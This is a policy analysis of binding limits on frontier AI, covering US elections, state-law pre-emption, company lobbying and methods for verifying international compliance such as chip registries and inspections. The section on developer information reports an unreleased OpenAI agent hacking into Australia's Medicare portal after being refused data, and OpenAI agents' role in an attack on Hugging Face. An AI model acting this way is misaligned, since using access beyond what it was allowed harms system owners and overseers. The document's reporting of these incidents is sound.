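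White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counts the AI and cryptocurrency industries together and reports that their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election. Most of the $250 million came from crypto, so the result is only weak evidence about AI.

The networks spent more on the Democratic primary in a Manhattan congressional district than on any other race. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him. The side that spent more lost, although people often describe the result as a victory for industry money.

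Defeating Bores also lost Leading the Future some support. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation, and the group's only named Democratic funder later distanced himself from it. The candidates it backed did not reliably agree with its funders, either. After it spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, he came out in favor of state AI regulations that its funders oppose.

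Concentrated interests do best when few people are paying attention, and in 2026 many people were paying attention to AI. By election day, two-thirds of voters told pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good, and forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. A Biden-era adviser quoted by Bloomberg expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than the AI industry's political spending.

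That is only partly encouraging for people who want binding limits. Voters were often angry about data centres near their homes, higher electricity bills and the threat to jobs. A politician could satisfy many of them by blocking a data centre without regulating how companies test frontier models, let alone signing a treaty with China.

### The fight over state laws

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so the main binding American rules on frontier developers are state laws. Congress could override them all at once with a pre-emption statute, and supporters of pre-emption have tried several times to pass one.

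| Date | Attempt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| November 2025 | Republicans sought support for new pre-emption language | No statute |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Set up a task force to sue states and cut some broadband funding for those with "onerous" AI laws |
| March 2026 | A White House framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No statute |
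| July 2026 | A proposed Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws | The FTC sought public comment |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill | Under revision |

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) covers most of this history, and Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) covers the November attempt. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to override state law without Congress.

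The FRONTIER Act covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Transparency and incident reporting are central to California's SB 53 and to the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The FRONTIER Act would also affect California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which concern independent certification and auditing. It would not affect state purchasing rules or protections for children.

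On 19 November the Democrat Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte, released an outline that would change it to pre-empt only state laws that protect people less than the federal one does. By the beginning of December, Obernolte had not agreed to the change and Trahan had not published the full text. No federal statute pre-empts the state laws, so they remain in force.

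The administration has had some success against state AI bills without a statute. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote and plans to bring the bill back.

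Companies have a reasonable case for a single national rule. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that conflicting state requirements are especially costly for small businesses. His association also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure depends on the association's assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

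The point about small businesses is much weaker for frontier rules, because very few companies train models above the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and those that do can afford to comply with several similar laws. With a floor, they would still face some differences between state laws, but the United States would have a national minimum to bring to negotiations with other governments. A ceiling with weak duties would prevent even California from requiring more.

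### When companies ask for rules

AI companies sometimes support regulation as well as oppose it. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Three days later, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

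On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord, which Trump called "morally binding", Infobae reports.

All this may be sincere. A company that believes AI is dangerous but expects its rivals to continue is like a player in a stag hunt. It would gladly slow down if the others had to, and only a government can make them. This fits Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause alone while calling for rules that would bind everyone. Anthropic also gave up defence business rather than remove its restrictions on how the Pentagon could use Claude, which is hard to explain as a way to make money.

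The other reading is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. A large developer can afford audits that would burden a new competitor. A voluntary accord can make a compulsory law seem unnecessary, and a mild national law can override, or pre-empt, stricter state laws. Some evidence supports this reading. The Institute for Security and Technology complained that OpenAI's proposed framework covered pre-emption in more detail than risk measurement. Brockman also funded Leading the Future, though he gave the money personally and OpenAI's own position is different.

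Much of the evidence fits both readings. OpenAI has lobbied for protection from antitrust law when competitors share information. Companies that agree to slow down together would need this protection, because their agreement might otherwise be illegal. But the protection would be just as useful to companies that wanted to keep prices high or newcomers out.

A company's positions on specific clauses would reveal more about its motives than its public statements, since a sincere company and a cynical one would both say they want sensible national rules. Trahan's revised bill is a good test, because a company that mainly wants safety should accept a federal floor, while one that mainly wants relief from state laws should insist on a ceiling. It would also help to know whether a company still supports a rule that is about to delay its own next model.

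Lobbying disclosures are of limited use here. Anthropic's latest filing lists bills on children's safety, chip exports and electricity costs, but not the changes the company asked for. Legislators could require companies to disclose the amendments they request. Until then, governments should focus more on what a proposal would require than on the motives behind it, because a strong rule constrains companies whether or not they are sincere.

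### What a Democratic Congress can change

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. This lets them control committees and demand documents and testimony. They have promised to investigate safety incidents at AI companies and chip exports to China.

Passing a law is much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. With everyone voting, that means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. A simple majority of the Senate could change the 60-vote rule but not the veto, which is in the Constitution, and Trump's term runs until January 2029.

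Treaties are harder to achieve. Only the president can conclude one, and 67 senators must then consent. According to Uuk, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said after the election that working with Congress was a chance to discuss global AI governance but would take time. But Congress cannot commit the United States to a treaty that the president doesn't want.

The new majority's most immediate power over binding limits is probably its ability to refuse to pass a weak federal law that overrides state laws. Industry usually benefits from the fact that blocking a law is much easier than passing one, but here the states now benefit. Democrats will also hold 30 governorships and have won full control of six more state governments, so the next binding American rules may well come from states.

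Congress can sometimes avoid a veto by adding a measure to a bill the president needs. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, reports that lawmakers from both parties are trying to add chip export restrictions to the annual defence bill, which also includes a pay rise for the armed forces. If they succeed, a future president will need Congress to remove limits that an administration could otherwise relax on its own.

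Even with the votes, Democrats have to decide who will write the bills. Some want a special committee on AI, but incoming committee leaders have lobbied against the idea to protect their authority.

### Laws take years and models take months

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine frontier developers under it until August 2026. Treaties can take longer, because governments must ratify them after agreeing on the text. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has not entered into force.

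AI moves much faster. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of task that leading models can complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling about every four months. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft that would have preempted state AI laws for three years. Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI." At the institute's estimated rate, task length would double nine times in that period, making the tasks about 500 times longer. The trend may not last, but even three doublings would make them eight times longer.

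Legislators can partly solve this by writing the duty into law and letting an agency update the technical thresholds, which it can do within months. But companies can then lobby the agency too, and a future government can weaken a threshold without the legislature's approval.

### Devices that outlast a government

In the earlier example, the government postponed its limit because doing so left it 1 point better off. It would keep its promise if anything made it more than 1 point worse off for postponing.

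The Senate's 60-vote rule and the president's veto make an American AI law hard to pass, but they would also make it hard to repeal. An executive order is easier to undo. Trump rescinded earlier orders on AI oversight, and a successor could cancel his with a signature. A government can also leave a law in place but stop enforcing it.

Sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, guard against mistakes, but they also let opponents end the law without having to repeal it. The US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994, expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. A review clause is safer for a limit that faces a well-funded lobby, because legislators must reconsider the law by a certain date but it stays in force unless they change it. States facing pre-emption, however, would be better off with a ban on their laws that expires than with one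 that legislators only have to review.

Automatic triggers bring a duty into force without another vote. The AI Act's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on schedule this way, but the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems before they were due to take effect. In 2011 the US Congress set up automatic spending cuts in case it failed to agree on a better plan. The cuts took effect in 2013, and Congress then relaxed the spending limits four times. A trigger puts the burden of acting on those who want relief, but it cannot stop a legislature determined to grant it. When a trigger depends on what an AI model can do, companies can also dispute the measurement, as Anthropic found with its own thresholds.

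Independent agencies are the classic remedy for time inconsistency, which is why many countries let a central bank set interest rates. The American record on AI is discouraging. The government has restructured and renamed its AI testing office, which now reports informally to the White House. The FTC is meant to be independent of the president, but it voted 2–0 to seek comment on a statement that advances his policy on state AI laws.

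Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 is a more hopeful example. It requires governments to set legal limits on emissions about twelve years ahead. An independent committee reports to Parliament on whether the government is keeping to those limits, and its reports can embarrass ministers, but it has no power to overrule them. The act has lasted under both main parties, although the Conservatives promised in 2025 to repeal it.

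Control over money may work better than formal independence. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) compares two voluntary American schemes. One, the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights of 2012, depended on Congress to make it law. Industry called the later draft excessive, privacy groups objected that it would override stronger state laws, and nobody introduced it.

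The government's cybersecurity framework, published in 2014, did better. Officials first built it into the audits that federal agencies already had to pass. In 2017 a new order gave agencies 90 days to report on how they were using it, and those that did badly risked cuts to their technology budgets. The framework is still voluntary for most private companies, but several states, including Ohio and Utah, have given companies that follow recognised security standards, including this one, a defence against lawsuits over data breaches. Companies that rely on this defence now have a concentrated interest in keeping the framework.

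## Can regulators and rival states check compliance?

Limits on AI development can survive lobbying and elections and still fail because nobody can tell who is obeying them. Developers know much more about their models than regulators do. Governments that agree on limits have a harder version of this problem, because they know little about what happens in one another's data centres, they have no legal powers there, and the host government itself may be cheating.

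### What developers know and regulators don't

A developer works with its newest models before outsiders know they exist. It chooses which tests to run and which results to publish, and it keeps the logs of what the models do. A regulator can demand much of this information, as the European Commission now does, but only if it knows what to ask for.

A break-in at Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, shows how long a government can remain unaware. In June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of public models, was doing research on medical spending. When it couldn't get non-public data from another Australian agency, it hacked into Medicare's statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages that the government released in November. In Australian time, it went as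 follows:

- 19 June: the agent breaks into the portal.
- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after looking back through billions of test and training runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails an address that the public uses to report security flaws.
- 11 September: staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: they confirm the flaw and take the portal offline.
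- 19 September: the news reaches the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

That is 92 days in all. OpenAI did not know about the break-in for up to 54 of them, and for at least 29 it knew but did not tell Australia. The last nine passed inside the Australian government.

If a legal reporting deadline of 15 days, like California's, had applied from 12 August, Australia would have heard by 27 August instead of waiting 29 days. The deadline would not have shortened the earlier period, when OpenAI had nothing to report. To shorten that period, a law would have to make developers monitor their models during training and testing.

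OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that an alarm now goes off if a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he credited the alarm with letting the company warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Kwon also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

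OpenAI recognised its part in the July attack on Hugging Face more quickly, but Hugging Face still knew about the attack first. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, according to OpenAI's technical report and coverage in Fortune. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, so it could not have told any government about its role until a week after the attack ended.

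Governments depend heavily on the companies' own accounts of such incidents. The agency that runs Medicare could compare OpenAI's account with its own server logs, but it had little reason to search them until OpenAI wrote to it. Anthropic told the same committee that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches in Australia. Few regulators could repeat a review of that size, least of all the EU's small evaluation unit.

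A government may also withhold the information it has. Before the Medicare breach became public, the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it unless both agreed. That reluctance would limit any arrangement between states to share information about incidents, including the channel that the United States and China announced in September.

Regulators can learn more by testing models themselves, provided they get the right model. Developers often change a model between outside evaluation and release, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). One remedy is to run the model in a protected area of a chip that computes a digital fingerprint of its code and weights. If the fingerprints from testing and everyday use match, the models are the same. But a match does not show that the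 test was good or that it brought out everything the model can do.

### When the law measures the wrong thing

Legislators usually look for something they can measure, because a law against "dangerous models" would leave developers arguing over which models it covers. For frontier AI, they have mostly chosen training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context Not Compute Is the Key to AI Governance*, point out that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all use it as a proxy for risk. They consider this flawed, partly because small models can also cause harm in sensitive settings.

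Compute thresholds can identify potentially dangerous models early. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives this as the main reason for using them, while accepting that the method is imperfect. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that training with more compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier. Compute is only loosely connected to risk because none of these correlations is perfect, and the connection could weaken over time.

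*The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes what happens when a legal proxy no longer serves the purpose of the law. A rule can cover things it was never meant to cover, or miss things it should have. Some error is acceptable. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but it is much easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely.

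New technology can make the error much larger. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million operations per second, because other countries might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons. Commercial computers improved so quickly that the government had raised the limit six times by the end of 2000, to 85 billion. By then, buyers could get around any limit by linking enough ordinary computers, but the government kept using the same measure until 2006.

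As computing gets cheaper, developers of fairly harmless AI models will cross a compute threshold. As training methods improve, other developers will be able to build dangerous models without reaching it. Raising the threshold would exempt more of the harmless models but also more of the dangerous ones, and lowering it would cover more of both.

Developers can also improve a model in ways the threshold does not count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses several:

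- letting a finished model do more computing each time it answers a question;
- distillation, which uses one model to train another that performs comparably but needs much less compute;
- fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute.

Governments can limit the damage by stating a threshold's purpose in the law and reviewing the threshold often. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives an example of a quick update. After Nvidia redesigned its AI chips to fit within American export limits, the Commerce Department announced new limits in October 2023 that took effect in less than a week.

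Governments can also rely less on compute thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. A regulator following this advice would use compute to decide which models to examine, then judge each one by what it can do.

Rival states would find it harder to use tests to check compliance, because they would have to agree on the tests and trust the results. They can at least count chips. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on limiting large training runs for a similar reason: researchers don't yet understand the dangers well enough to say which AI development is safe.

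A state that wants to evade a treaty will also look for ways to follow its wording while defeating its purpose. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so they were technically never "in orbit". The two governments did not agree on wording that covered these missiles until 1979.

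### Why a short lead makes cheating harder to deter

The value of inspections depends on how quickly a cheater can benefit. Suppose a state that secretly breaks an agreement gains 10 points if it builds a useful lead before anyone finds out. If inspectors catch it first, it loses the lead and is penalised 5 points. Inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of catching it each month.

If the state needs a year to build a useful lead, it has about a 7 per cent chance of staying hidden that long. Cheating is then worth 0.07 × 10 − 0.93 × 5, or about −4, so the state should comply. If it needs only three months, the chance of staying hidden is 51 per cent, and cheating is worth 0.51 × 10 − 0.49 × 5, or about 2.7, even with equally good inspectors and the same penalty.

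| Time needed for a useful lead | Chance of staying hidden | Value of cheating | Monthly chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 7% | −4.0 | 9% |
| 3 months | 51% | +2.7 | 31% |

Other governments could instead raise the penalty, but in the three-month case it would have to exceed 10.5, more than double. Barrett's doubts about whether states would carry out severe punishments apply here too. And if the cheater gets its lead, it may be strong enough to ignore any later penalty.

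Poor inspections also harm honest states. If a government keeps its promise but cannot prove it, its rival has a reason to race. In a stag hunt, where each side cooperates only if it expects the other to, that is enough to end the cooperation. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) therefore treats it as a separate problem that states may be unable to show they have no hidden chips.

### How one state could check another

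Scher and Thiergart looked at dozens of ways to check compliance, assuming that a cheating state might spend billions of dollars to avoid detection. They don't expect any single method to be reliable, but they aim to combine several so that a forbidden training run would take more than a hundred times as long.

| Method | Development time, as estimated in November 2024 | What the inspected country exposes |
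|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Under a year | Who owns AI chips and where they are |
| Counting chips in data centres | Under a year | The site and its equipment |
| Satellites | Under a year | Only what is visible from above |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Under a year | Potentially anything staff know |
| Limits on connections between chips | Under a year | The network equipment, but not the code |
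| Re-running parts of a training run | 1 to 5 years | The full training record, inside a trusted data centre |
| A secure processor that monitors or limits each chip | 2 to 5 years | Ideally, only whether the chip complies |

These are estimates of the work remaining, so they don't mean every method will be ready by 2029. They also cover only the technology, and negotiating access could take much longer.

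#### Counting chips

The simplest check is a register of AI chips that records each owner and location. It can reveal that chips have gone missing from a declared site. New chips are relatively easy to add because fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced ones. Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that there were millions of these and knew of no central record of them.

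Barnett's more recent assessment is similar. Most AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centres, but smuggled chips may have left no records for investigators to follow. States that expect a limit might also stockpile chips before it takes effect.

Chips could eventually report their own location. Servers around the world would send a chip a signal and time its answer to calculate the farthest away it could be. Each chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key. If a government extracted the key, another device could use it to answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart expected these location checks to take two to four years to develop, and doubted that existing chips protected their keys well enough against a capable state.

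#### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors can visit a declared data centre, check a random sample of chips against the register and install cameras to check that nobody removes them. They can do this with existing technology, and nuclear arms treaties provide a precedent. But inspectors will miss sites that a country hasn't declared, and they can't tell what chips are doing by counting them.

One way to check compliance is to read the developers' code. This requires no new technology, but it exposes some of a country's most valuable secrets.

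Inspectors could also make forbidden training impractical. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data very quickly, whereas a finished model can answer questions on far fewer. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips and restrict the connections between the groups. The chips could still run a chatbot but could not efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best options if governments need something soon, because it uses existing equipment and doesn't expose any code. However, it could interfere with legitimate work on images and video, and better ways of training over slow connections could defeat it.

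Inspectors could also measure how much power chips use. Training a model produces a different pattern of power use from running it, but a determined state could disguise training as ordinary use by doing it more slowly. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting inspectors see the code briefly while they record the power pattern of an approved task. They would then need to see the code again only if the pattern changed.

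#### Accounting for chip time

A data centre could log its training runs in enough detail for someone to repeat them. Inspectors would re-run short sections on computers that both governments trust and check that the results match. If they can account for enough of the chips' time this way, too little remains for a secret training run.

Small gaps in monitoring can add up across data centres, though. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and inspectors can account for 95 per cent of their time. The remaining 5 per cent comes to 360,000 chip-hours a month. A forbidden run that would occupy 100,000 chips for 90 days needs 216 million chip-hours, so one data centre would take 50 years to complete it using only the unaccounted time. A hundred such data centres working together could do it in six months.

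Legitimate training can also conceal extra work. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that nominally needs 10<sup>25</sup> operations might use 1.5 times as many. A state could cheat by claiming that its chips were repeating calculations when they were training something else.

The greatest practical obstacle is finding computers that both governments trust. Each would worry that the other had tampered with the equipment to copy its models. Scher and Thiergart think resolving this concern could take years of joint work.

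#### Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers

Intelligence agencies can look for a country's undeclared data centres without its permission, using satellite images, electricity records, informants and hacking, but their evidence is often ambiguous. A satellite image is unlikely to show whether a data centre contains AI chips. A cluster of 5,000 chips would not stand out for its electricity use either, since it uses about 6 megawatts and about 500 data centres worldwide already had a capacity of more than 10 megawatts.

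People can reveal things that cameras cannot, including whether a company follows loosely worded safety promises. Inspectors could interview researchers in a neutral place, and governments could offer asylum to whistleblowers. These methods have long precedents and need no new technology, but they risk exposing almost any secret a researcher knows. They would also miss problems that staff have not noticed. An inspector who interviewed OpenAI's researchers in July might not have learned of the Medicare breach, because the company's review had not yet found it.

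#### Building the rules into hardware

The most ambitious idea is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. In one version, a small secure processor sits beside an AI chip inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could record what the chip does, limit which other chips it communicates with, or require a licence that expires unless an international body renews it.

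A device fitted to chips could detect or block forbidden work without revealing a model to inspectors. It would work even on chips whose location nobody knows, but it would miss any chip that lacked it. A manufacturer could also secretly build a weakness into the device for its own government to exploit.

Putting a separate processor beside existing chips should be faster than redesigning the chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated that adding the processor would take one to three years and that new chips with the protection built in would take two to five, including the time to replace most of the old ones.

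#### Access instead of technology

Governments can make up for immature technology by giving inspectors more access, which is Scher and Thiergart's main reason for optimism, but access is what rivals are least willing to grant. Reading a rival's code would also show how close the race is, which can encourage the risk-taking described earlier. Methods that protect secrets are therefore worth funding, even if more intrusive ones are available sooner.

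In 2026 Barnett still described reliable monitoring as a goal for governments, and did not assume they would trust it. If they didn't, they could open all their workloads to inspection or, as a last resort, switch off their AI chips and let the other side's inspectors confirm it. Switching the chips off would be easy to verify but would give up all the economic benefits of running AI on them. By contrast, he argues, preparing now so that governments could restrain AI later if they wanted to would cost relatively little.

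Barnett, Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. This gives them a reason to present verification as achievable, so their admission that most of the methods aren't ready is more credible.

### Can anyone verify software?

Sceptics can make a strong case that AI is poorly suited to control by treaty. A model is a computer file, and the weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. According to Barnett, a government could delete a dangerous model but could not prove to others that no copies remained. A frontier model may also need only a few chips to run, even if training it took 10,000 or 100,000.

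The usual reply is that inspectors should focus on training, because a state needs a very large number of specialised chips to build a frontier model. Chips are physical objects made in a handful of factories. If inspectors can track nearly all the chips, it matters less that they cannot track files, because nobody will be able to create the most dangerous ones.

This reply is convincing for today's largest training runs, but it weakens every year as compute needs fall. Barnett cites estimates that the compute required to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model now takes 100,000 chips to train. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000. A state could train the same model on 5,000 chips after about two years and nine months at the slow end of the range, or about nine months at the fast end.

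The range is so wide that governments have little idea how long their inspections would work. The fastest estimated rates may not last long, but better chips would shorten both periods.

A state may not have to wait, because it could divide the 100,000 chips into 20 clusters of 5,000 and train the model across all of them. Scher and Thiergart suggest that even if this cost 30 per cent more, a determined government could afford it. Inspectors who looked only for enormous data centres would miss the clusters. They would have a better chance of noticing that 100,000 chips had left the factory and never been registered, so detecting this kind of evasion depends more on tracking chips than on finding buildings.

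Military sites are harder to check, because governments may already keep large numbers of AI chips there and may refuse to admit a rival's inspectors. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities, which would be much easier to do before the centres are built.

How much this matters depends on what a treaty is for. Watching the largest collections of chips could remain useful for many years if governments are worried about whichever models are most capable at the time, because better methods also help those with the most chips. But if they are worried about a fixed danger, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, they have to watch more and more chips as the compute needed to build such a model falls.

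Barnett expects that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would also have to restrict some research into more efficient training. Inspectors could track leading researchers and interview them regularly, which may be feasible while only hundreds or a few thousand people have the necessary skills. But researchers can move to countries that refuse to take part, and a state is no more likely to open a classified research programme to inspectors than a military data centre. If AI systems could do the research, interviewing people would achieve much less.

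Governments can also lose some of these options for good. Barnett thinks a refusal to allow inspections can be reversed, and that recovering chips that have spread into hidden sites would be difficult but possible. He thinks it is almost impossible to undo advances in training methods or the creation of a dangerous model. This is a good reason to begin tracking chips before governments agree on a treaty. Even if the talks failed, a register would be useful for enforcing domestic laws and export controls.

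## What have international talks bound states to so far?

No treaty in force requires a government to register AI chips, admit foreign inspectors to its data centres or stop a dangerous training run. Years of negotiations between governments over AI have produced one treaty and a long series of declarations. How much each one limits states depends on what it requires, whom it binds and what happens after a breach.

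### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe adopted a Framework Convention on AI in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. According to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), legal scholars regard the convention as the first binding international treaty on AI.

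A framework convention sets broad principles and leaves each state to decide how to carry them out. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the Council of Europe's choice of this form to a feasibility study from December 2020. According to the study, it was too early for detailed duties, states would accept general ones more readily, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

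The text published by the Council of Europe (2024) obliges each party to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Among other things, a party must:

- have measures for assessing and reducing risks, including tests before first use "where appropriate";
- make sure that people whose rights an AI system significantly affects can get enough information to contest its decisions, and can complain to an authority;
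- give one or more independent bodies the job of overseeing compliance;
- report to the other parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that.

The treaty comes closest to limiting AI in a clause that requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government can comply by considering a ban and deciding against it, and the clause doesn't mention AI training.

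The treaty's principles apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, which includes most frontier development, each party chooses between applying the principles and taking "other appropriate measures", and can change its choice at any time. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists three such choices. Norway will apply the principles to companies, and Ukraine will take other measures. The EU will apply the principles through its own AI Act, so the treaty adds little to what companies already have to do there.

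Stoyanova compared the published drafts and found that negotiators weakened the protections, partly by deciding to regulate private actors only indirectly. They did much of the drafting in confidential sessions, and the public records don't show which governments wanted the change.

The treaty also excludes research and development on AI systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty might therefore cover a model that broke into a database of health records during testing. It would be harder to apply to a dangerous training run that had not yet affected anyone.

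The treaty sets no fines for parties that break it and creates no court to hear disputes. The parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and their regular conference can make recommendations. A party can also leave with between three and four months' notice. The treaty's strongest effect may be indirect, through human rights law. Stoyanova argues that its principles could guide the development of human rights standards. Judgments of the European Court of Human Rights bind members of the Council of Europe, but not the United States, Canada or Japan, which have also signed the treaty.

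#### The security exemption

Parties to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law. The treaty doesn't cover national defence at all, which the European Commission (2025) attributes to the Council of Europe's founding statute. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the security exemption a blanket one and notes that it covers any type of organisation, according to the official explanatory report. A company building a system for an intelligence service would therefore be exempt too.

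The EU's AI Act has a similar exclusion for AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Governments favour such clauses because they don't want outside bodies examining secret programmes, and many would probably have refused to sign without the exemption.

Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for security and for most private activity to limit the treaty's effectiveness. The security exemption would be a particular problem for any limit on frontier AI, because the same model can have civilian and military uses. Businesses use Anthropic's Claude to write software, for example, and Mother Jones (2026) reports that the Pentagon is using it in the war against Iran. A government that wanted to keep racing could describe a training run as a national security project. Its rivals would have to assume that it was doing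 so, and they would lose the assurance of mutual cooperation that a stag hunt requires.

#### One ratification in two years

A state that signs a treaty expresses support for it but normally becomes bound only when it ratifies. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

By 23 October 2026, the EU and 20 states, including the United States and the United Kingdom, had signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, since the EU is not one. If all four arrived by the end of December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027.

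China has not signed the treaty. Because it took no part in the drafting, it could join only by invitation after the treaty enters into force, and every existing party would have to agree. The United States could ratify the treaty and still be bound to very little, because a federal state can reserve the right to respect its internal division of powers. The treaty would then bind the federal government, which could only encourage states such as California to follow it in their own areas of authority.

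Even before they ratify the treaty, signatories have a duty under the law of treaties not to act in ways that would defeat its object and purpose. The treaty's principles are so general that it is hard to think of an AI project that would clearly do so.

The slow progress is odd given Barrett's theory that countries readily join agreements that require little of them. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio summarises, offers an explanation. He describes the convention as "expressive hard law", a treaty that is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal. A government gets credit for supporting human rights as soon as it signs. Ratifying adds little credit and requires legal checks, negotiations between ministries and often a vote in parliament. It would also activate the conference of the parties, which could not punish anyone but could, over time, turn vague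 principles into expectations that governments would find awkward to ignore.

### Summits and the United Nations

Governments have also held a series of AI summits, beginning at Bletchley Park in England. None of the resulting declarations is legally binding, so a government that ignores one risks only criticism.

| Summit | What governments endorsed | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A statement recognising frontier AI risks and promising cooperation | Yes | Yes |
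| Seoul, May 2024 | A plan to identify thresholds for severe risks | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | Principles for inclusive and sustainable AI | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Voluntary cooperation to spread AI's benefits | Yes | Yes |

The most specific promises came from companies. In Seoul, sixteen of them pledged to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. In February 2026, Anthropic, one of the sixteen, dropped its own commitment to pause, and no government had any legal means to object.

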